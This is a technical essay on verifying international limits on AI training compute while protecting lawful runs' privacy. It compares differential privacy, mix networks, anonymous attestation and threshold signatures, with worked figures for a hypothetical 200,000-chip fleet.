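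One-sided differential privacy protects sensitive records by requiring any result from a sensitive record to be reasonably likely from every other record too. A non-sensitive record can still sometimes produce a result that no sensitive record could. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a method that releases each non-sensitive record with probability 1 − e^(−ε) and never releases a sensitive one. A missing record could therefore be sensitive, or it could be a non-sensitive record withheld at random.

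In a treaty, each complete history would count as one record, and lawful histories would be marked as sensitive. The rule would then require a violation to go unnoticed with probability at least e^(−ε) × (1 − f), where f is the false-alarm rate. The table compares the highest possible detection rates when f is 1%.

| ε | All histories must look alike | One-sided rule | Only lawful histories must look alike |
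|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 64% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% | 100% |

The one-sided rule gives up some detection to hide whether a record was sensitive, which here means whether the state complied. A compliant state wants the verifier to know that it complied, so the Pufferfish version suits a treaty better.

*DPOAD* (2022) describes a similar system outside arms control. The system finds anomalies in outsourced data, reducing privacy for unusual records while preserving it for normal ones.

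### What the rule must specify

The treaty would have to define exactly when a history becomes unlawful. At 40% utilisation, the example run passes 10²⁶ FLOP after about 58 days. Until then it has broken no rule, so its reports must look like those of any lawful run, and the verifier learns of the violation when 64% of the computation is already done. If the treaty instead required a licence for any run on more than, say, 20,000 chips, an unlicensed run of that size would be a violation from its first day and could show in the next report.

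The limit on ε has to cover the whole series of reports. A limit of ε = 1 per week would protect little after three months, because the privacy loss from each report adds up. The rule also has to state what the rival may already know, including that chips in a run change together and that power cuts are public. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that leaving out beliefs a rival could reasonably hold produces a bad privacy definition.

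It also matters who generates the noise, because the verifier could subtract any noise it generated, and the reporting state could choose a convenient number instead of drawing one at random. With a noise scale of 50,000, an honest draw would be −50,000 or lower about 18% of the time, so a state could cancel out an entire run in one report without arousing much suspicion.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that addresses a related problem. An operator could average out the noise by repeating a query, so the system runs queries on secure hardware and keeps a ledger that limits what each query may do with the data and how often it may run. Guarantee processors could run the queries and keep the ledger for a treaty, if both sides trusted them.

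False records are a harder problem. If a state hacks its guarantee processors so that a forbidden run leaves exactly the same records as a lawful service for users, any report based on those records has the same probabilities as if the service were real. The rule keeps those probabilities within a factor of e^ε of the ones for every other lawful history, so the original bound applies again. With ε = 1 and 1% false alarms, the verifier detects at most 2.7% of such runs.

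The exemption for violations therefore helps only if a violation leaves records that no lawful use of the chips could produce. Power readings could provide such records, but sending a fast meter's readings directly to the verifier would expose lawful runs too. The readings would have to go into the same protected computation as the chips' records. That computation would then report only whether the readings and the records agreed.

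## Does hiding which chip sent which report help?

Hiding which chip sent which report makes it harder to tell which chips are in a run and where they are. It does much less to hide the run's start or size, because the verifier can still count the reports.

To hide which chip sent a report, a state would need both a mix network, which hides where a message came from, and an anonymous signature, which proves that some chip in the fleet wrote the message without revealing which one. A report signed with a chip's own key identifies the chip even if it travels through a mix network, and a report sent straight from a data centre carries that site's network address, which is how researchers traced Ethereum's validators. No published treaty proposal seems to combine the two tools.

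### How relays hide a sender

*Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) introduced the mix network for e-mail. To send a verdict through one, a chip would encrypt it with the verifier's public key, then encrypt the result with a relay's public key, adding random digits each time. Without the random digits, anyone could guess the verdict, encrypt the guess and check whether it matched the encrypted verdict. Guessing is easy when nearly every verdict is "compliant".

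The relay collects messages from the whole fleet, removes its own layer of encryption and sends them on in alphabetical order. The messages all have the same length, so someone watching the relay can't match what comes out with what went in. The relay also discards repeats, because an attacker could otherwise send in a copy of one chip's message and identify it by seeing which message came out twice.

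A relay knows how its own inputs and outputs match, so Chaum proposed a chain of relays, with one layer of encryption for each. A single honest relay is enough to hide who sent which message, even if an attacker runs all the others.

*The Loopix Anonymity System* (Piotrowska, Hayes and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea for people who want their messages to arrive within seconds. The sender picks a random delay for each relay, which replaces batching. Everyone also constantly sends dummy messages to hide when they are really communicating. Some dummies loop back to their sender, which helps reveal whether an attacker is blocking traffic.

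Chips that report once a day don't need that speed, and batches may protect them better. In *LLMix*, Mavroudis and Elahi (2025) trained a language model on simulated traffic to guess who had sent a message. It guessed correctly more often with random delays than with batches that had the same average delay.

### Signing as one of the fleet

In a group signature scheme, each member has its own private key, but the same public key works for checking everyone's signatures. *Scrappy* (2023) describes a manager who adds and removes members, signers who belong to the group, and verifiers who check the signatures. Direct anonymous attestation is a stricter version for security chips, in which not even the manager can tell which chip made a signature.

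A treaty's verifier could therefore be the manager without learning which chip signed what. It couldn't safely leave the job to the reporting state, which might enrol 50,000 imaginary chips to report in place of a hidden cluster. The state, in turn, should check that all its chips use the same group key. If the verifier gave each site a different key, it could tell the sites apart by seeing which key fitted each signature.

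According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), every Nvidia GPU has a unique identity key fused into its hardware, and the matching certificate identifies the device. To hide which chip sent a report, guarantee processors would need their own anonymous signing, which is easy to get wrong. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, found severe shortcomings, including incorrect security proofs, in the version that an international standard for security chips had adopted.

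### What the verifier loses

When reports are anonymous, the verifier can't link a chip's reports over time, so it can't see that two chips keep changing status in the same hours. Without that pattern, it can't tell which chips in the example fleet are part of the run.

| What the verifier might try | Named reports | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips with each label | Yes | Yes |
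| Group chips that change status together | Yes | No |
| Estimate a run's size from chips that show two interruptions | Yes | No |
| Look up the run's chips in the register | Yes | No |
| Match a fall in the number of reports to a power cut | Yes | Yes |
| Compare one site's labels with heat images of the site | Yes | No, only for the whole fleet |

Mixing the verdicts hides which chip sent each one, but the verifier can still count them. If each verdict includes a label such as "idle" or "training", the number labelled "training" jumps when the example run begins, just as a published total would. Mixing hides a run's size and start only if all lawful verdicts look the same.

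Extra details in the reports weaken anonymity further. Mathewson and Dingledine, in *Practical Traffic Analysis*, point out that messages no longer hide one another when an observer can tell them apart by kind. If each verdict gave the chip's model and only one site had the newest model, a jump in "training" verdicts from that model would show where the run was.

If 50,000 chips stop reporting, the number of verdicts falls from 200,000 to 150,000, however well the relays shuffle them. Dummy messages can't hide the drop, because the verifier has to be able to tell a dummy from a verdict. Otherwise, the state could use dummies to stand in for missing chips. The better remedy is for guarantee processors to keep reporting even when their chips aren't working.

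Anonymity also helps a state that has hacked its guarantee processors. If reports named their chips, the verifier could notice that every chip registered at a hot building was reported idle. Without names, it could only compare the fleet's total number of "idle" verdicts with the capacity of all the cool buildings, which satellites can estimate only roughly.

### One report from each chip

The verifier also has to know that each chip reported exactly once. Otherwise, one chip could sign 50,000 anonymous verdicts on behalf of a hidden cluster.

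Some versions of direct anonymous attestation solve this with a "basename", a word or number that every signer includes when computing its signature. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) explains that a verifier can link two signatures from the same signer only if they have the same basename. A treaty could use the report's date as the basename.

The chip turns the basename into a number and raises that number to the power of its secret key to get a tag. In the toy version below, each tag is the remainder after dividing the result by 23.

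| | Week 11 (basename gives 2) | Week 12 (basename gives 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A, secret 5 | 2⁵ = 32, tag 9 | 3⁵ = 243, tag 13 |
| Chip B, secret 3 | 2³ = 8, tag 8 | 3³ = 27, tag 4 |

If chip A reports twice in week 11, both verdicts have the tag 9, so the verifier counts only one. In week 12, chip A's tag is 13. Real systems use such large numbers that nobody without the secret key can work out that 9 and 13 belong to the same chip. The signature also proves that the tag comes from a member's key.

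The basename should change with every report. If chips reported every hour but kept the same tag for a week, the verifier could again pick out the tags that changed status at the run's interruptions. It could then estimate the run's size quite well, though it couldn't follow any tag into the next week.

Counting the different tags shows how many chips are missing but not which ones. The number may be enough for compute accounting, since a treaty can tolerate a fixed number of missing chips, but inspectors need to know which chips are missing. One solution is for each chip to confirm its presence under its own ID and send its label separately and anonymously.

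Inspectors could also use the tags to check a sample of chips for missed reports. If an inspector asks a chip to sign again with an earlier week's basename, the chip reproduces its tag from that week, and the inspector can look for the tag among that week's verdicts. If 1% of the fleet had failed to report, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. The check reveals the label each sampled chip reported that week, so a state would want inspectors to choose weeks before any run it still wanted to hide.

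### Finding a faulty or stolen chip

The verifier learns from an anonymous "not compliant" report that some chip has broken the rules, but not where to send inspectors. Chaum's design lets the verifier trace a single message if every relay cooperates. Each relay in turn reveals the random digits for that message, which identifies its sender and nobody else. If the reporting state runs one of the relays, it can refuse, so the treaty would have to treat a refusal as a violation.

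A stolen key is harder to deal with. If someone extracts a chip's key and copies it to another device, that device can sign valid verdicts. The tags limit the damage because each key still counts only once per report, so a state would need 50,000 stolen keys to cover for 50,000 hidden chips. If the original chip and the device with the copied key both report, their tags match, and the verifier learns that a copy exists but not which chip to remove.

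*Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes two ways to remove a member. The manager can regularly issue new keys to everyone except the removed member, or the verifier can check each signature against a list of revoked keys. New keys would suit a treaty if they came with the firmware updates that flexHEG devices might need every three months. Each chip would identify itself to collect its key, so the verifier would learn every quarter which chips had checked in, without needing any labels.

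A drawback of the list of revoked keys is that anyone who knows a chip's secret key can calculate all its past tags and read its whole history. A spy who extracted the key from one chip in the run could use the verifier's old records to find out when the run began.

Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID can revoke a member without knowing that member's secret key. *CACTI* (2020) explains that it does this by listing one of the member's signatures, without revealing who made it. Other members then prove that the signature isn't theirs. The number of proofs grows with the list. With 1,000 revoked signatures, the example fleet would have to make about 200 million proofs each time its chips report.

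### Watching for months

Mixing protects one batch much better than a long series of batches. In an intersection attack, an observer compares many batches and looks for what changes when a particular sender is present. Danezis's *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* showed that this takes little more than averaging.

Suppose 10,000 people use a mix that sends messages in batches of 100. Bob receives an average of 0.01 messages in batches without a message from Alice and 0.11 in batches with one. The difference suggests that about a tenth of Alice's messages go to Bob. If Alice writes equally often to ten people, an observer needs about 64 of her messages to identify those people with 95% confidence, according to Danezis's formula.

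All chip reports go to the same recipient, so an attacker would instead try to link chips to labels by checking whether batches that include a given chip have more "training" verdicts. A fleet that reports daily has a natural defence, because every chip is in every batch. Mathewson and Dingledine extended the attack to more realistic networks, including some with dummy traffic, but found that it may fail against someone who sends the same number of messages every round indefinitely.

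Mavroudis and Elahi simulated 100 people who sent messages at irregular times. Their model chose correctly between two possible senders 58% of the time after one message and 96% of the time after about 21. They call perfectly balanced batches completely impractical for human users, but chips can easily produce them by each sending one message at midnight.

Hiding which chip sent which report works less well when chips drop out. *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (2013) warns that people who send linkable messages can quickly lose their anonymity if users come and go. Giving chips new tags every day prevents their reports from being linked across days, but a power cut can still reveal what a whole site was doing, as it can with published totals. If a site with 20,000 chips loses power and the number of "training" verdicts falls by 20,000, the whole site was training.

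A single chip is much safer. If the number of "training" verdicts normally varies by about 50 from day to day, the verifier would need to observe one chip's absence on roughly 10,000 days to learn whether it had been training. More advanced attacks also need a lot of data. *Meet the Family of Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, 2019) found that the attacker's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of batches observed. Its simulations used 20,000 batches, which a fleet reporting daily would take 55 years to produce. The attack therefore mainly threatens large groups of chips that go missing together, which are what a state most wants to hide.

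Tor would be a poor substitute for batches because it forwards traffic almost immediately. In *The Cost of Stability* (2026), researchers attacked their own hidden Tor service by repeatedly contacting it and following the traffic from relay to relay. They found its network location in all nine experiments. The attack depended on a route that stayed the same for a long time, so chips should also avoid fixed routes through such networks.

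### Delay, extra traffic or weaker anonymity

*Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2017) showed that no system can have all three of strong anonymity, little delay and little extra traffic. Strong anonymity means that an observer of the entire network has only a negligible chance of identifying a sender. Without delay or dummy messages, too few other messages are travelling at the same time to hide the sender's message.

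That study left out systems whose users work together to protect one another, as a fleet under one owner could. In *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (2020), Das and colleagues found that such systems can do better than the earlier result predicted, but that user coordination is not enough to escape the trilemma.

A treaty can accept the delay. Chips that report daily could wait hours for a full batch, and the verifier would hardly notice when a training run lasts months. Ethereum's validators couldn't wait that long, because each has a vote due every 6.4 minutes. *Evaluating Tor-based Location Privacy for Ethereum Validators* (2026) examines a way to send those votes through Tor. The chips' traffic would also be light. A Loopix relay can handle more than 300 messages a second, so 200,000 verdicts would take it about 11 minutes.

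### Who would run the relays?

Petrie and Aarne doubt that rival states would all trust any one organisation with deep access to their AI programmes. Their point is about verification in general, but it also applies to relays. A chain of relays avoids the problem because each side needs to trust only one relay, which it can run itself.

Suppose the verifier runs a relay that collects the chips' messages and passes them to a relay run by the reporting state. The verifier's relay checks off each chip in the register, shuffles the encrypted messages and signs the batch. The state's relay shuffles them again, removes the last outer layer of encryption and delivers the verdicts. The verifier then knows which chips reported and what the verdicts contain, but not which verdict came from which chip. If the state's relay drops a verdict, the batch will be one short.

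The verifier could try to expose a chip by holding back all the other messages and filling the batch with messages of its own. To prevent this, each chip could add a named signature that only the state's relay can read, and the relay could refuse any batch with too few signatures. The signatures would reveal nothing new to the state, since it already knows what its chips are doing.

This arrangement shows the verifier which chips are missing, and so which site has lost power. A state that objected to this could put its own relay before the verifier's, so that the verifier saw only how many chips were missing. The verifier's relay would still be useful to the state, because a third country's spies would have to break into both relays to trace a report.

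Sending each report through a random selection of relays would be a mistake here, though large networks usually route messages this way so that no machine has to handle all the traffic. If the verifier ran half the relays and each report passed through five at random, one report in 32 would pass only through the verifier's relays, and the verifier could trace it to its chip. In the example fleet, that would expose about 6,250 chips a day.

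*Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (Ingo, Druschel and Garg, 2026) proves how many relays each message needs to pass through in such networks. For a million messages, five to seven relays per message give strong anonymity if the attacker controls none of the relays. If the attacker controls 10% of them, the proof gives no guarantee with fewer than 13 per message. If the verifier controls half the relays, the paper's formula requires about 40 per message for a fleet of 200,000 chips. A fixed chain of two relays completely mixes the state's reports as long as the state's own relay is honest.

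Either side could still stop the reports by switching off its relay. In Chaum's design, relays sign their receipts and batches, so the two sides would have evidence of which relay had failed to pass messages on. The treaty would have to set a deadline for repairs, after which the chips would report by name or inspectors would visit the sites.

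## Can one threshold signature speak for the whole fleet?

One threshold signature can show that nearly all of a fleet kept to the rules without revealing a lawful run, as long as every guarantee processor can sign whether or not its chip is working. A threshold signature is valid only if at least t of the n key holders take part. Under a treaty, the guarantee processors would hold the keys, and each would sign the same message, such as "this chip kept to the rules in week 11", unless its chip had broken the rules. The verifier would then receive one signature of under 100 bytes instead of 200,000 shuffled verdicts.

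### How chips share a key

Secret sharing splits a secret number into pieces called shares. Any t shares are enough to recover the number, but fewer reveal nothing about it. *Towards Scalable Threshold Cryptosystems*, by Tomescu, Chen and colleagues, describes the classic method, which Adi Shamir invented. A dealer draws a random curve that starts at the secret and gives each participant one other point on it.

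If t is 2, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 4x. Chip 1 gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 11, and chips 2 and 3 get 15 and 19. Any two chips can combine their points to find the line and its height at x = 0, which is 7. A single point fits a line with any height at x = 0, so one chip's point reveals nothing about the secret. A larger t needs a more complicated curve, which takes t points to determine.

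The chips shouldn't reassemble the key, because whoever did so could sign for the whole fleet. BLS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, let the chips sign without reassembling it. The signer turns the message into a number and raises it to the power of the secret key. If the message becomes 2 and the key is 7, the signature is 2⁷ = 128. In the threshold version, each chip uses its share of the key as the power.

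| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the key | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Share of the signature | 2¹¹ = 2,048 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 2¹⁹ = 524,288 |

A computer called the combiner puts the signature shares together. From chips 1 and 2 it calculates 2,048² / 32,768 = 128. From chips 2 and 3 it calculates 32,768³ / 524,288² = 128. Both pairs produce the correct signature without anyone calculating the 7. As with the tags on anonymous verdicts, real systems use numbers too large for anyone to work back to the key.

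*DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System* (2018) calls this property uniqueness, meaning that the group's signature on a given message is the same whichever members sign. The signature would still be 128 if all three chips had sent shares. The verifier therefore learns that at least t chips signed, but not which ones or how many more.

### Two rounds or one?

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, specifies another method. It also shares the key by Shamir's method and produces signatures that look like a single signer's, but signing takes two rounds. In the first, a coordinator chooses the signers, and each sends it a pair of one-time numbers. In the second, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of those numbers, and each signer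 replies with a signature share.

FROST would be awkward for a large fleet. With 190,000 signers, the list of their first-round commitments would be about 18 MB, and sending it to all of them would take about 3.5 TB for each signature. Every chosen signer must also finish the second round. At the failure rate that Kokolis and colleagues measured at Meta, a one-minute gap between rounds would leave about a one in ten chance that a server failed and spoiled the signature. Connolly and colleagues point to an add-on called ROAST that handles such failures.

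BLS signing takes only one round. In *tBLS* (Bacho, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for the US standards agency NIST, each signer calculates its share alone, and the combiner can check each share separately. Chips could therefore send their shares at any time before a deadline, which suits a treaty much better than a scheme with several rounds.

Both methods would fail against a large quantum computer, which could work out the fleet's secret key from its public key. A state that secretly built one could sign for a fleet that had stopped complying. The state still couldn't find out which chips had signed an old BLS signature, because the signature doesn't contain that information.

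### How many chips may stay silent?

The treaty has to set t below 200,000, because some chips will always be broken. If t is 190,000, up to 10,000 chips need not sign. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is below a limit of 10²⁶, but the same chips would exceed it after about 290 days. The verifier couldn't tell whether a different set of broken chips was missing each week or the same 10,000 were missing every time.

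The next table compares several choices of t. It uses the same worst case as before (H100s at full speed with 8-bit numbers) and the same estimate of about 1,300 chips out of service at any time.

| t | Chips that need not sign | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | FLOP in a year, worst case | How often an honest fleet fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | Practically never |
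| 198,000 | 2,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Practically never |
| 198,500 | 1,500 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | About one week in 40 |
| 198,700 | 1,300 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | About every other week |
| 200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Practically every week |

Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the best choice is probably 198,500, which matches the earlier tolerance of 1,500 missing chips.

The allowance also covers chips whose guarantee processors have found a violation, because a refusal to sign looks the same as a breakdown. Up to 1,500 chips could therefore break the rules without any visible effect. A separate alarm message wouldn't help much, since the state relays the messages and could drop it.

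False tamper alarms would also use up part of the allowance. An alarm that wipes a device's private key would presumably also wipe its share of the fleet's key. Petrie and Aarne list keeping false alarms rare among their design goals. If one chip in 400 wiped its key by mistake in a quarter, those wipes would use up 500 of the 1,500 places in the allowance.

### Signing while the chip is off

Suppose the developer pauses the example run to fix a fault, which breaks no rule, and switches off its 50,000 chips. If those chips can't sign, at most 150,000 signature shares arrive. The signature then fails at every value of t in the table, which exposes the run because the verifier learns that something large has stopped.

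The guarantee processor therefore has to sign even when its chip is idle or switched off. This is easier if the processor is separate from the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe several options, including replacing the server's management controller, a small computer that normally stays on while the rest of the server is off. A guarantee processor built into the AI chip might lose power along with it, so it would need its own power supply or enough time to restart and sign before the deadline.

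All the chips have to sign the same message, so "kept to the rules" must cover every lawful use of a chip, and also chips that sit idle. If idle chips signed one message and training chips another, each group would need its own signature and threshold, and the sizes of the two groups would start to leak again.

If there is one message and power is reliable, the threshold signature works like a single yes-or-no report. It hides lawful runs equally well, and hacked guarantee processors would defeat either one in the same way.

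### Who makes the key?

The verifier can't tell from a BLS or FROST signature what t, the number of chips needed to sign, was. A signature that needed 198,500 chips looks just like one that needed a single chip, so the verifier has to be sure that whoever made the key set t correctly and that nobody kept a copy of the whole key. If the reporting state dealt the key shares using Shamir's scheme, it would know the whole key and could sign without any chips.

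In distributed key generation, participants create the shares together and nobody holds the complete key. Tomescu and colleagues estimated that their method would take 2.3 hours for 260,000 participants, compared with eight days for earlier methods. Combining 130,000 signature shares took six seconds, so combining 198,500 should take about ten. The key generation times leave out network delays and the extra work if participants accuse each other of cheating. The method also relies on public parameters that a trusted party must create first.

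A treaty might need only two dealers, the state and the verifier. Each would draw a random curve and send every chip one encrypted point on it, and each chip would add its two points. The fleet's key would be the sum of the two dealers' secrets, so neither side would know it. The verifier would also know that forging a signature took at least t shares, because it had drawn one of the curves itself. Tomescu and colleagues' method takes about eight minutes of computing for one dealer to serve 131,000 participants, so two dealers could probably serve the fleet in half an hour.

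### Naming the signers, or hiding them

Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* divides existing threshold signatures into private schemes, which hide the signers, and accountable schemes, which reveal them. A company might use a private scheme to conceal which of its servers are online. A bank that needs three of five executives to approve a transfer would want an accountable scheme, so it can identify who approved a fraudulent transfer.

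Ethereum is a large system that records who signed. Heimbach and colleagues explain that it divides the validators in each slot into 64 committees, and a few members of each committee combine its votes into one BLS signature. With about a million validators, a committee has roughly 490 members. The combined signature comes with a list that uses one bit per member to show who voted. Ethereum needs this list because it rewards and penalises validators individually, and the list also lets researchers study which validators fail together. For the example fleet, a similar list would take only 25 KB a week, but it would let the verifier follow every chip again.

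Boneh and Komlo's scheme, TAPS, combines the two kinds. The signers make an accountable signature, and the combiner encrypts it and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid. Anyone can check the proof, but only the holder of a tracing key can decrypt the signature and see who signed. The combiner also knows who signed, which wouldn't matter under a treaty if the state ran the combiner.

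The scheme is meant for small groups, typically of fewer than 20. The signature has to record who signed, so it needs at least one bit per member. For 200,000 chips, the signature would be about 160 KB in the more compact of the two practical versions and about 19 MB in the other. Tracing the signers in the compact version would take roughly 200 billion steps for this fleet, or several weeks on one processor core, which may be acceptable because tracing is rare.

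Tracing would be most useful against a state that kept the same 1,500 chips silent every week. The verifier could have 13 weekly signatures traced and check whether the same chips were missing from all of them. Broken servers normally return after repair, so a fixed group would look suspicious. But the verifier most wants to know which chips are missing when too few sign, and in those weeks there is no signature to trace.

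The scheme's privacy depends on who holds the tracing key. If the verifier holds it, the scheme is no more private than Ethereum's, and a spy who steals the key can read all the old signatures. If the state holds it, the state can refuse to trace. Boneh and Komlo suggest splitting the key among several parties, so a treaty could require the state and the verifier to use it together, or let neutral countries replace a state that refused. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits both the combining and the tracing among several parties.

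Boneh and Komlo also describe a weaker version, which allows much smaller signatures but lets the tracer only confirm or reject a suggested list of signers. It would suit a state that is willing to name the chips that signed, if the verifier doesn't trust the state's word.

### What device swarms report

Engineers face a similar problem when they check the software on "swarms", large groups of small connected devices such as factory sensors. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes a range of results that such a check could return, from a single yes or no for the whole swarm to the state of every device.

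*SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) arranges the devices in a tree. Each device checks its neighbours further down and reports up the tree how many devices have passed and how many there are in total. The verifier receives only the final totals, so maintenance staff from another company could check a factory's devices without learning how the factory is set up. A device that doesn't answer counts as compromised. The paper reports simulations of swarms of up to a million devices.

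SEDA would be unsafe for a treaty because each device trusts those below it. A state that broke open one guarantee processor near the top of the tree could report any totals. *SANA*, by Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, removes this weakness by combining signatures instead of counts. Most devices sign a default message, such as the approved software version, and the combined signature lists only the devices that signed something else or nothing. In a simulation, checking a million devices took 2.5 seconds, and the machines that combined the signatures didn't have to be trustworthy.

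*ESAU* (2026) lets an untrusted cloud server check a swarm's devices on the verifier's behalf. *SANA* explicitly sets privacy aside, so a verifier using it on a fleet would receive the names of about 1,300 broken chips in a normal week. In the week of the pause, the verifier would also receive the names of all 50,000 chips in the run, unless their guarantee processors could sign.

| Scheme | What the verifier gets in a normal week | What it gets if 50,000 chips are silent |
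|---|---|---|
| Threshold BLS | One signature, from at least t chips | No signature |
| TAPS | One signature, which the tracing key can link to its signers | No signature, and nothing to trace |
| Ethereum's combined signatures | A signature and the names of the signers | The names of the other chips, and so of the silent ones |
| SEDA | Two totals | The number of silent chips |
| SANA | A signature and the names of the exceptions | The names of the silent chips |

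Counting silent devices as compromised is harsh, but a treaty would need some version of that rule. *PADS* (2018) points out that a healthy device may be silent because it is busy, saving its battery or out of range, and it classes such devices as "unknown" instead. It also warns that a compromised device can stay out of range on purpose. A state could likewise keep compromised chips silent if the treaty attached no consequences to "unknown" status.

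### Sites and servers

A state might prefer to organise signing by site, but thresholds at two levels can let it hide more chips than a single threshold would. Suppose the fleet has ten sites with 20,000 chips each. A site passes if 95% of its chips sign, and the fleet passes if nine sites do. The state could leave out one whole site and 5% of the chips at each of the others, or 29,000 chips in all, compared with 10,000 under a single 95% threshold. Those 29,000 chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

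There is little need for separate site thresholds, because all the signature shares together come to about 10 MB, which one computer can easily collect. A better way to reduce the number of signers is to let one guarantee processor sign for a whole server with a weight of eight, which would cut the fleet's signers from 200,000 to 25,000. *hinTS*, by Garg, Jain and colleagues, describes a version of BLS that supports such weights without extra overhead.

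### When the fleet grows

Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic-FROST* that most threshold schemes assume a fixed t and a fixed set of participants, but neither stays fixed in a fleet. If the state buys 20,000 chips and each receives a new point on the old curve, t stays at 198,500 while the fleet grows to 220,000. The number of chips that don't have to sign rises from 1,500 to 21,500. t therefore has to rise too, which requires drawing a new curve and giving every chip a new share.

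The timing of that change can reveal more than the size of the fleet, which the verifier will learn from the register anyway. A new set of shares in the second week of March, for example, would show when a new site was about to start work, perhaps just before a large run. Replacing all the shares on a fixed schedule, whether or not the fleet has changed, would prevent this. The schedule could follow the firmware updates that Petrie and colleagues suggest every three months. New chips would then have to wait up to three months to join, and unless the treaty had another way of checking them in the meantime, they would sit idle at the state's expense.

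Making spare shares in advance would avoid the wait, but each spare could sign in place of a hidden chip. Retired chips cause the same problem, because their shares keep working until the shares are next replaced. After that, the old shares can't be combined with the new ones to sign.

Garg and colleagues' scheme would make changes simpler because the signers wouldn't have to generate keys jointly. Each signer creates its own key, anyone can calculate the fleet's public key from the signers' public keys, and the group can choose t later. But the fleet's public key changes whenever a chip joins, so the state would still have to add new chips in batches to hide the date each one joined. According to He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), existing schemes of this type either can't handle signing groups that keep changing or become too slow as those groups grow. A fleet that changed four times a year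 would be less demanding than the blockchain committees they consider.

### After a failed signature

If a signature fails, the state should first wait. For a report covering the week to Sunday, it could collect signature shares until Wednesday and always deliver the result then. A repaired server would have three days to catch up, and the verifier wouldn't know that any shares had been late. ERASMUS has devices check themselves on a schedule, without waiting for a request. Guarantee processors that kept records of such checks could still sign for a past week after a network failure.

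During those three days, the state can search for the problem privately. The combiner sees which signature shares are missing. To find faulty shares, it can use a test described by Bacho and colleagues that checks many at once. If a batch fails, the combiner can keep halving it and testing the halves, which finds one bad share among 200,000 in about 18 rounds. The verifier learns nothing from this search, whereas asking each site for a signature would show it which site had the problem.

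If there is still no signature on Wednesday, the verifier learns that more than 1,500 chips didn't sign, but not how many, which ones or why. The treaty could allow one such week. Even without the extra three days, an honest fleet would fail to produce a signature two weeks in a row by chance only about once in 30 years. A forbidden 90-day run with working guarantee processors would cause about 13 failures in a row, so waiting for a second failure would delay the response by only a week. A long power cut could also cause two failures, but the state could usually point to public evidence of it.

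After a second failure, the state would have to account for the missing chips. It could give a neutral organisation a list of them, along with the individual signature shares from all the others. The organisation would check that every chip not on the list had signed, and tell the verifier only how many were missing. If the two sides couldn't agree on an organisation, the state could try to prove the same thing with a zero-knowledge proof, which would take much more computing.

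Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the chips on the list. If at least 5% of those chips were secretly working, a sample of 59 would include one or more of them about 95% of the time.

| Step | What the verifier learns | Extra time for a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Late shares and private search | Nothing | 3 days |
| First failed week | More than 1,500 chips were silent | 1 week |
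| List and neutral check | How many chips were silent | Perhaps a few days |
| Inspection | The location and condition of about 59 chips | Until the inspectors arrive |

An inspection can reveal far more than the signature did. If all the missing chips are at one site, the first visit shows where the problem is, and the inspectors may see what else is there. The state could limit what they see by bringing the chosen servers to a separate room. Inspectors could also visit every site each time and check some chips that had signed, so that the rest of the verifier's government couldn't infer from their route where the missing chips were.

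A verifier that wanted more access could try to cause false alarms. It might attack the state's network so that shares arrived after the deadline, or insist during negotiations on a threshold t so high that an honest fleet would often fail to reach it. Sending the shares by several routes would make the network attack harder. The state should also run the combiner, because a verifier that ran it could discard shares and blame the chips.

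The treaty could remove most of the verifier's incentive to cause failures by fixing the number of inspections in advance. If the verifier has 12 visits a year and a failed signature only affects how it uses one of them, causing a failure gains it no extra access. But the state could exploit a strict limit by causing harmless failures until the verifier had no visits left. The treaty could therefore allow extra visits after, say, the third unexplained pair of failures in a year. Ordinary breakdowns would almost never produce that many in an honest fleet, so reaching that number would suggest that the state had a serious technical problem or something to hide, or that the verifier had sabotaged its network.
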